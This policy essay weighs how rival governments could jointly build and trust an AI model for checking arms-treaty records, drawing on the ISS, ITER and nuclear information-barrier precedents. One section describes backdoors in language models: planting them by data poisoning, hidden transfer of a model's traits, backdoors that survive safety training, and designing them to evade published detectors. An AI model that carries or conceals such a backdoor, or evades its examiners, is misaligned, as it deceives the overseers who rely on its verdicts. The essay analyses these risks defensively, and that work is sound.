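One of the two countries, or a third, would have to host the finished model. Inspectors from both sides could seal the machines and guard the building. If the seals failed, the host could obtain the weights and, much worse, the other country's missile records.

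Either side could propose an update, and both would have to approve it. Comparing the old and new files would show which weights had changed but not what the changes did, so the partners would have to repeat most of their tests. If an update fixed a weakness, both governments would also learn that earlier versions had it.

### Applying the three divisions of work

The space station's partners each supplied different parts. An AI project could be divided similarly, with the United States providing the data centre and doing the pretraining, and China doing the post-training. The handover would be simple, since a file of weights has a standard format. Under Article 19 of the station treaty, partners must share the data needed for interfaces, integration and safety but can protect much of the rest. In a jointly built AI, almost everything affects safety, because engineers from either country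 could plant a backdoor during their stage. Each government would therefore ask to see all of the other's work, and neither could protect much.

Under ITER's approach, each country would build a complete model to the same specification, and both models would examine both countries' records. If the Chinese model found China's records inconsistent, that would be very persuasive, because China would have had no reason to rig its own model that way. But if each model cleared its maker and accused the other country, the inspectors would have learned nothing. This approach would leak little know-how but cost about twice as much as building one model. Two models that learned from much the same internet text could also miss the same forgery, a weakness like the one ITER discovered when two manufacturers used the same welding method.

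In a common laboratory, mixed teams would choose the data, write the code and decide how to reward the model. With this arrangement, the rivals would see the most of each other's work and so have the best grounds for trusting it, but they would also learn the most from each other. CERN can accept this sharing of knowledge because it publishes its results anyway. A treaty laboratory could come close to CERN's position by using methods that were already public.

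The most practical arrangement is probably a shared laboratory for data, code and post-training, with tests that each side writes alone. Most judgements about what the treaty means belong in the shared laboratory. Pretraining requires fewer such judgements, and the partners might be able to skip it.

### A product that both sides can keep

A model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A partner that left could take a copy of the entire product and the other would still have it, so neither would face the loss that has helped keep the space station partnership together.

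A private copy of a treaty model would be dangerous even if no partner withdrew. A government could test forged records on its copy, change whatever the copy flagged until the forgery passed, and then submit the successful version to the official model. The partners therefore need, from the first day, to stop each other from holding a usable copy.

A departing partner couldn't take back its contribution either. The space station's partners have always known who owns which module, but no section of a finished model's file is the Chinese data or the American code. During training, each example slightly changes a great many weights, and later examples change the same weights again. Engineers can train a model to suppress particular knowledge, but the only sure way to remove one partner's data is to train again without it.

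A departing partner could also use the knowledge it took for other purposes. A model that can spot a missing launcher from maintenance logs could help an intelligence agency find launchers that the treaty doesn't cover. The methods used to train it could improve commercial products, and unlike ITER's magnet makers, the partners could not keep their methods secret from each other.

AI also develops much faster than the older projects did. Nearly seven years passed between Russia's invitation to join the space station in December 1993 and the arrival of the first resident crew in November 2000. ITER's first fusion experiments are due in 2035, fifty years after Gorbachev proposed the project. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the best models anyone can download trail the best closed models by about three months for some abilities and more than six months overall. At that rate, a joint model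 that took seven years to build would be more than ten generations out of date when it was finished.

Being out of date matters less for an AI that checks treaty compliance than for a commercial model, because the limit on launchers doesn't change every few months. But the tools for forging records would keep improving, so the partners would need to finish the first version in a year or two and agree in advance how to replace it.

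### Training in two countries at once

Training the model in both countries would avoid putting all the chips under one government. Conventional training makes this impractical because thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step. Newer methods let each site work alone for a while and then merge its changes with those from the other sites.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind that produced a model with 72 billion weights. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight advanced Nvidia chips, trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates over ordinary internet connections. The chips were therefore working about 94.5 per cent of the time. The model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. So the method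 works at a useful size, though the model was well behind the leading ones.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google similarly trained a 12-billion-weight model across data centres in four regions of the United States, with connections of two to five gigabits per second. In benchmark tests, models trained with this method averaged 64.1 per cent, against 64.4 per cent for conventional training. Google also mixed two generations of its own chips in one run without losing quality. That is encouraging for a project with American chips at one site and Chinese chips at the other, although chips from different makers would be harder to combine.

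Training in two places would let each country guard its own machines, but it would not solve the copying problem, because every participant in both projects held a full copy of the model. The Google system can keep training when only one site is reporting. This protects a company against hardware failures, but it would also let one state finish training the model after the other withdrew.

The partners would also need to check the updates they received. In the *Covenant-72B* run, a validator tested a sample of updates to see whether each reduced the model's errors on a small batch of data. This test catches participants who send useless updates or copy someone else's work, but a backdoor that left ordinary performance unchanged could still go undetected.

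### Holding the model in pieces

If each country held only some of the model's layers, neither could run it alone. This arrangement would come closest to the mutual dependence between the space station's partners.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion weights divided into seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained it over the internet, most of them with consumer graphics chips. Each machine held one stage and passed its results on. The system processed 63 per cent as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional data centre, so the same training would take about 1.6 times the computing power. Two governments could afford much better connections than the volunteers had, so they would probably lose less efficiency.

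No contributor ever had all the weights. But Pluralis Research, the company that organised the run, had its own machines in every stage and saved copies of the stages during training. Two states would have to do without such an organiser or give the job to someone both trusted.

Over a long run, a participant might also collect the pieces one at a time by leaving and rejoining under new names. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, designed a defence. Suppose one piece ends with a table of weights V and the next begins with a table U. The system picks a random table T, multiplies V by it and multiplies U by its inverse:

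V × U = (V × T) × (T⁻¹ × U)

The two changes cancel out, so the model as a whole behaves as before. The system then deletes T and soon repeats the process with a new one, so pieces copied on different days do not fit together.

This added 1.6 per cent to training time and about 3 per cent to response time. An attacker who collected every piece at different times still needed about 60 per cent as much computing power to make them work together as training from scratch would take. Long and colleagues ran these experiments on single machines, with models of roughly a billion weights or fewer.

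The defence assumes that any attacker controls only a small share of the machines, but the United States and China would each control half. The holders of neighbouring pieces also both receive each new T before deleting it, so a partner that took part throughout could keep a record of them. A partner with half the layers would also see the exact inputs and outputs of the missing half, which are good data for training an imitation of it.

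Dividing the weights would also make the model harder to trust. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents anyone from inspecting the complete weights, even to check the model's safety. The partners could examine the whole model together before dividing it, but they would then need proof that no copy remained.

The division wouldn't protect the missile records, either. Whichever rival ran the first layers would receive the records directly, and the other might be able to reconstruct them from the intermediate results. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) cites attacks that reconstructed a user's input from such results.

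### Encryption and sealed chips

Cryptography can protect both the weights and the records while the model runs. In one method, secret sharing, the partners split every number into random-looking parts. The number 7, for example, might become 52 on an American computer and −45 on a Chinese one. Neither part reveals anything about the number by itself, but the two computers can calculate with their parts by exchanging messages, and they combine only their parts of the final answer.

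The protection is strong, but it makes the computation extremely slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that a version with three computers took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with seven billion weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes per token for a system with two parties, the arrangement that rivals would want. At that speed, an explanation of 300 tokens would take 40 hours.

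A treaty check is one of the few jobs that could tolerate such delays, since inspectors may have weeks and need only a one-word answer. The model would still have to process the records first, which could take far longer than writing the answer. It would also have to be small. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems of this kind and found none that had run a model with more than 13 billion weights. They project that a 70-billion-weight model would take minutes to hours per token. Most of the systems are also designed for participants who follow the procedure and only try to learn from the data they handle. A government might break the procedure to change the answer, and guarding against this would slow the system further.

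Sealed chips are much faster. They keep data and weights encrypted in memory, so even the operator of the data centre shouldn't be able to read or alter them. The hardware also produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, which both governments could compare with the version they approved. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that this protection slowed well-configured models by 1 to 3 per cent, including one with 229 billion weights, and slowed training on eight chips by 10 to 13 per cent.

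Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business, and measured the protection's overhead without testing whether it can be broken. The signatures depend on keys from Intel and Nvidia, both American companies, so China would have to believe that neither had given the US government a way in. The United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

| Method | Largest model tested | Measured cost | Could a partner copy the whole model? |
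|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate sites, compressed updates** (Lidin and colleagues) | 72 billion weights | Chips idle about 5.5% of the time | Yes |
| **A different stage on each machine** (Avraham and colleagues) | 8.6 billion | 63% of normal efficiency | The organiser could |
| **Pieces that keep changing** (Long and colleagues) | About 1 billion | 1.6% more training time, 3% slower to respond | Hard for a small participant, easier for a permanent partner |
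| **Secret sharing and encryption** (Das and colleagues) | 13 billion | Minutes per token, even at 7 billion | No, if both follow the procedure |
| **Sealed chips** (Asad and Grunseid) | 397 billion running (229 billion for the running cost given here), about 43 billion training | 1–3% slower running, 10–13% slower training | Not unless the seal fails |

The methods with modest overhead either leave everyone with a copy of the model or require trust in somebody, such as an organiser or a chipmaker. Secret sharing requires the least trust, but it works only for small models.

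### Older models and a smaller task

The partners could start from a model that anyone can download instead of building one from scratch. They would skip pretraining, the most expensive stage, and neither would reveal its pretraining secrets. Both could examine the complete weights before agreeing to use them. Since the original would already be public, only the joint post-training would need protection.

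The partners would need to check an open model's background. Few developers publish all their training data, so the partners might not know what the model was trained on. A model from either country would also make the other suspicious. *Covenant-72B* is an interesting candidate because its developers trained it mostly on public web text and published the weights from several points in training. But at least 70 participants contributed, many of them unknown, and a government could have been among them. Licences can also be a problem. Abecassis and colleagues point out that Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit most military uses, and lawyers could argue about whether arms control counts as a military use.

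Limiting the task would help with nearly all these difficulties. A model that only had to compare launcher records with a treaty would not need to write software or discuss chemistry, and might be small enough to run under secret sharing. If it could give only three answers, it could reveal little about the records. Training it would involve few methods that a leading company would want to keep secret. The partners would still have to find out whether a model with 7 or 13 billion weights was good enough at the job, especially against skilled forgers.

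A sensible first version would therefore be a small open model that a mixed team post-trains on fictional records. The partners could run it in a guarded building in a third country, using secret sharing if they could tolerate the delay, or sealed chips if they could agree on a manufacturer. They would still need a rule for destroying the post-trained weights if one partner withdrew, and a way to check that no copy had left the building during development.

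### Laws that stand in the way

Existing law would restrict even this modest project. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A data centre in a third country would avoid shipping chips to China, but could still need American licences if China had a share in it. American law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export, even if the engineer is in the United States. Mixed teams would therefore need permission for some technical discussions as well as for equipment.

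China's Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending important data abroad, and is the background to Roach's call for reciprocal data rules. China also controls exports of some AI technologies. The missile records would be secret under both countries' laws, which is another reason to train the AI on fictional records and bring the real ones only to the sealed machine.

The science agreement between the United States and China would not help, because the extension they signed in December 2024 leaves out AI. It runs until August 2029 and covers subjects such as climate, oceanography, geology and influenza data (Lan, 2024, *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed*). *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the agreement is now limited to basic research, and ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China* lists quantum computing as another excluded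 field. The renewal still drew protests in the United States, and a State Department official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that Washington still had "significant concerns" about China's technology strategies.

Leaving AI out of that agreement does not make joint work on AI illegal. The two governments could write the project into the arms treaty, along with the export licences and data transfers it would need. Congress made an exception of this kind when NASA needed seats on Soyuz. A treaty model would need supporters in Congress who thought checking China's launchers was worth as much as those seats.

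## Whether both sides could accept the finished AI as neutral

Even if Washington and Beijing granted every permission and a mixed team finished the treaty model, both governments would still have to believe its answers, including the unwelcome ones. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station never faced this problem, because their partners mostly agree on what it means for the machines to work. A treaty model would be used to judge disputes between its makers, so an error could help one at the other's expense. The government that benefited would have no reason to report the error, and the other might be unable to tell whether the answer was rigged.

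Helping to build the model would not prove that it was neutral, because engineers can vouch only for work they saw and understood. Fermilab's designers missed the flaw in their own magnets, even though nobody was hiding anything.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two governments on checking nuclear disarmament, distinguishes trust from confidence. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, while confidence rests on evidence. Two states can trust each other very little and still be confident that they would notice cheating. The paper warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake one for the other. Engineers who had spent two years building a model together could make the same mistake.

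### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

The closest hardware precedent is equipment for checking nuclear warheads. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead. They can check by measuring the radiation from the container, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the weapon's design.

An information barrier is meant to solve this problem. It takes a full measurement inside a sealed enclosure, compares it with limits both sides have agreed on, and shows only a pass or a fail, usually as a green or red light. The treaty model would work in much the same way, giving only one of three possible answers.

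The host, which owns the weapon, has to know that the measuring device leaks nothing. The inspectors have to know that its indicator light reflects what is in the container. Satisfying either side alone is fairly easy, but MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that both will want the last private look at the device before it is used, and whoever looks last could tamper with it.

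### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began working out how the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project for six years, describes the work in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The partners considered tracking warheads from the moment they left their missiles, but settled on an easier arrangement in which the agency would accept secret items for monitoring without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts. They also looked for an instrument that could measure freely without being able to pick up secrets, but found none and chose an information barrier instead.

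American, Russian and IAEA specialists set out the design in Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. The device would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount. It had no hard drive, and its software was stored on read-only chips. If anyone opened it during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase the data.

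The device had an open mode, in which inspectors could measure a known sample and see all the readings, and a secure mode, in which they saw only the lights. The measuring computer received no signal indicating the mode, so it could not be programmed to work correctly only when inspectors could check it. Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, and engineers spent a long time looking for the causes because that mode hid the diagnostic readings too.

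By November 2001 Russia and the United States had almost settled on a model agreement, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. They declared the project complete in 2002. In the final report, the working group said it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. Mayhew (2021) is more cautious in *Verification Is Possible*, noting that the partners were still debating how to show that the equipment could be trusted. The project ended before all three could design, make and test it together, as they had agreed they should, and this unfinished work matters more for a neutral AI than the part that succeeded.

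American and Russian laboratories carried on without the IAEA. Russian engineers built the device, called the AVNG, in the closed city of Sarov, and demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. According to *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010), the American observers did not enter the secure area where the machine stood. They sat in a conference room with a telephone link, and each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's tests.

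To check that the video was genuine, the Americans telephoned requests, such as "smile and wave at the camera", and looked for the response on the recording. Each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear in that day's video. They also chose one of the samples for the Russians to measure.

The AVNG gave the right answer for every sample, including a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut down correctly when the operators opened a door or cut the power. For the secure test, they filled in a groove that marked a container as unclassified, so the machine would treat a known sample as secret. They did not measure a real weapon part.

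The observers had more than the video to give them confidence. They had followed the design for years and recognised all the components, and the plutonium samples arrived under seals that the operators checked on camera. Still, *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) concludes that such measures generally cannot produce absolute confidence. The IAEA would also have had to examine the machine for itself before using it.

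### The UK-Norway Initiative

Britain and Norway started a similar project in 2007, the first of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They designed an information barrier together, and each built a prototype. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe an exercise in Norway in June 2009 in which the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and Britain supplied the inspectors from "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. Both prototypes worked, but Torland supplied all the equipment the inspectors used inside the dismantling facility, and the exercise did not include checking whether Torland had tampered with it.

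A later version of the barrier measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and the engineers then improved its accuracy. They also wrote its software twice, in an ordinary programming language and in instructions close to the machine's own, to learn which was easier to check. In their 2015 paper, the two governments still called the barrier a research tool and said using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

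In another exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, the hosts would not explain how their containers were made, for security reasons. The Norwegian inspectors therefore could not judge how well the seals or the radiation detector would work, and worried that the hosts might fool the measurement. Even a neutral treaty model could be deceived in a similar way. If a government kept two sets of maintenance logs and submitted the false one, the model might accept it.

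### Joint design, random choice and simpler machines

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose a way to satisfy both sides. The two countries design the device together and allow no "black boxes", meaning parts that one side does not fully understand. The host then examines several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and another to take home and pull apart.

Choosing the copies for inspection and use at random makes cheating risky for the host. If the host rigged three of six copies, the inspectors would have a 50 per cent chance of taking home a rigged one. The host would have a 30 per cent chance of getting a rigged copy into use while the inspectors took home a clean one. If the host rigged all six, the inspectors would certainly take home a rigged one, but they would still have to recognise the fault.

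Both sides must also make sure that nobody alters either copy of the machine after the selection, which is hard when one copy stays in the host's weapons facility. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010) say in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that the method changes the problem without solving it, because inspectors gain time and privacy to examine one copy but have to keep track of both.

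A fault can also stay dormant until it matters. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, built a radiation detector and tested attacks on it. In one, hidden software added false counts only during the hours of the treaty inspection, so that a weapon missing a tenth of its radioactive material could pass. Their defence is to run the device through a secret random series of settings before the host gets access, record the results, and repeat the same series afterwards. This exposed both attacks they tried. But the method needs a recording made when the device was known to be clean, and a model that two rivals had trained together might never have been known to be clean.

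Other researchers have made the device simpler. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier built around an Apple IIe home computer, whose processor has about 4,200 transistors. Kütt and Glaser argue that nobody designing a chip in the 1970s could have planted a flaw to defeat a treaty device that did not yet exist. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no computer. It has about 500 parts, all large enough to X-ray, and only 15 of them handle the sensitive signal. It could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The team has not yet worked out how to certify the parts, and says that somebody could substitute a rigged one.

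Kütt and Glaser wrote that thirty years of work had produced no information barrier that both a host and an inspector would fully accept. Getting both sides to accept an AI would be harder. A fairly small language model with seven billion weights has 14 million times as many adjustable parts as Kowitt's device. Inspectors could read every weight exactly, which they can't do with the transistors inside a modern chip, but they would not know what most of the weights did.

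### How well a backdoor can hide

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical test of a model's answers will find. For one simple type of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an examiner who has the whole model and its training data. The proof does not show that anyone has done this to a large language model. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that, for some simple kinds of task, a backdoor can be neutralised without being found.

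Experiments on language models support the same conclusion as the 2022 proof. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues trained one model on strings of numbers that another had written. They filtered the numbers and could see no meaning in them, yet the trained model picked up the other model's preferences and, in some tests, its harmful tendencies. This happened when the two had started from the same or a closely matched base model. A treaty project that began with a public model would face this risk, because both governments could get the same base. The project could reduce the risk by accepting only training examples that people had written.

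In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to create a backdoor in a model, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show that a subtle bias would be as easy to plant.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Anthropic researchers reported in January 2024 that backdoors they had planted survived standard safety training. Training a model against its bad behaviour sometimes made it better at hiding that behaviour.

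Detection has improved as well. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that can find backdoors without knowing the trigger in advance. It requires access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

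These results are a good reason to give examiners full access. They give less reason to trust an examination that finds nothing, because in each case researchers were looking for something that other researchers had planted. A government's experts could read the same papers and design a backdoor to evade the published methods.

### What each check could show

Joint records are the easiest check to make on a treaty model. Before training, both sides would compute a digital fingerprint of every data and code file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. After training, they could use the fingerprints to show that nobody had swapped a file. Training also uses random numbers, and both sides should contribute to these, because a partner that chose them alone could pick ones that suited it. But the records would not show that a training example both sides had approved was harmless.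 They would be more useful after a fault was found, when investigators could use them to trace which side had supplied the data.

The partners could check whether the host had followed the agreed procedure by repeating parts of the training run. If the log divided the run into 1,000 stretches and the host had altered 20 of them, rerunning 50 at random would have a nearly two in three chance of including at least one altered stretch. If the host had altered only one, the chance would be 5 per cent. Post-training a small model takes little enough computing that the partners could repeat all of it. They should use the same type of chip as the host, because different chips round numbers differently and the host could disguise tampering as a rounding difference. Even a complete rerun would miss a backdoor in the agreed data, because the retrained model would learn it too.

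Identical copies are easier to make in software than in hardware. Each side could test a copy privately, and a digital fingerprint would show that the official model was the same file. This would largely settle the dispute over who inspects the weights last in private, but not the same dispute over the chips that run them. Each side would have to run its tests in the guarded building, with a limited number of questions and without seeing the other's, so that neither government could practise forgeries on its copy.

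No number of test questions would rule out a secret trigger. If the trigger were a particular ten-digit number, there would be ten billion possibilities, and a million random guesses would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The partners could leave less room for triggers by converting all the records into a fixed table with a few agreed columns, much as designers of information barriers remove every unneeded function.

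Testing copies would be better at finding ordinary bias. Examiners could submit the same logs twice, labelled once as American and once as Chinese, and see whether the answers differed. They could also mix fictional records with real ones, much as the AVNG kept its measuring computer separate from the signal for open or secure mode. This would work only if the AI could not distinguish the fictional records from the real ones.

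Outside examiners could look for faults that neither government wanted to report. The IAEA would have had this role in the Trilateral Initiative, but its inspectors could never have seen the secret measurements. Examiners of a treaty model would have an easier job if the partners had trained it only on fictional records, because they could then see all the weights and data. If they found no backdoor, that would be some evidence, though not proof, that there was none, especially if the examiners came from several countries.

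Together, these checks would make cheating difficult and expensive, and a government caught cheating could lose the treaty. That may be enough if the AI's role is small enough. Under New START, the United States and Russia accepted fairly light checks on inspection equipment. Vavrek and colleagues explain that the host could partly take apart the inspectors' detectors for up to eight hours, and that the inspectors then did little more than confirm that the detectors responded to a known radioactive source. The detectors were mainly used to show that an object was not nuclear, so neither country relied on them for much. Similarly, an AI used only to direct human inspectors could be acceptable with weaker proof than one used to decide whether a country had broken the treaty.

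### One judge or two

Goldstein and Salib propose two national versions of one base model. Giving each country its own AI would remove some of these difficulties, but it would not provide a common judge. Each government would shape its own version, so the two would be most likely to disagree where the governments did. A backdoor in the shared base could also survive in both versions.

If each country built a complete system alone, neither would have to trust the other's engineers, but the inspectors would need a rule for when the two systems disagreed. If both systems had to agree on a finding of cheating, each government could rig its own to block any finding against it. Accepting a finding from either system would instead let each government rig its own to accuse the other.

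The two systems would also disagree when neither side had cheated. If each made independent mistakes on 5 per cent of records and could answer only "consistent" or "inconsistent", they would give different answers on 9.5 per cent, or 95 out of 1,000 records. Human inspectors could investigate these disputes, but the inspectors would then be the common judge.

| | Would there be a common judge? | Main way to cheat | What happens in a dispute? |
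|---|---|---|---|
| **One shared model** | Yes | Plant a backdoor during joint work | One answer, which the loser may call rigged |
| **One base, two national versions** | No | Tune one's own version, or plant a fault in the base | Two answers, and somebody else must choose |
| **Two separate systems** | No | Rig one's own system | Two answers, and somebody else must choose |

The British and Norwegian prototypes suggest a compromise. The two countries built them separately from a joint design, so different results would have pointed to a fault in one device. American and Chinese teams could likewise train the treaty model separately, using the same data, code and random numbers on two sets of machines in the guarded building. If the resulting model files matched, the partners would still have a single model, along with good evidence that nobody had interfered with either run. They would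 then have to concentrate on checking the data, because a fault there could affect both runs.

Separate national AI systems would still provide a useful second opinion on the shared model, especially when one of them flagged its own country's records.

### Disputes about fairness that inspection cannot settle

Whether somebody has planted a backdoor to steer the AI secretly is a question of fact, even if examiners can't answer it. The two governments could also disagree openly about what a fair judge should do, and examining the weights wouldn't settle that.

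American and Russian experts had an argument of this kind during the Trilateral Initiative, in separate talks on disposing of surplus plutonium. Mayhew describes a proposal to seal the plutonium in glass with highly radioactive waste. The Russians thought a country could too easily get it out again. The Americans thought the radiation would be enough of a deterrent, especially as the United States had other plutonium that would be easier to use. Both sides understood what the glass would do, but they disagreed about how hard recovery had to be for disposal to count as irreversible, which better instruments could not have settled.

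A treaty model would raise similar questions. Suppose one country submits 1,000 records, the other submits 100, and the model wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest records from each. The first country would face about 20 false accusations and the second about two. The first could call this unfair, while the second could reply that the model had treated every record alike. Raising the threshold for flagging the first country's records could even up the numbers, but the model would then miss more of that country's real violations.

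Before training began, the partners would have to choose between these standards and decide how certain the model must be before it answers "inconsistent". They would have to write both decisions into the treaty so that examiners could check whether the model followed them. The designers of the AVNG made a similar choice when they set its limit at two kilograms of plutonium. If one government later decided that the rule was unfair, it would have to reopen the negotiation, because more testing of the model would not help.
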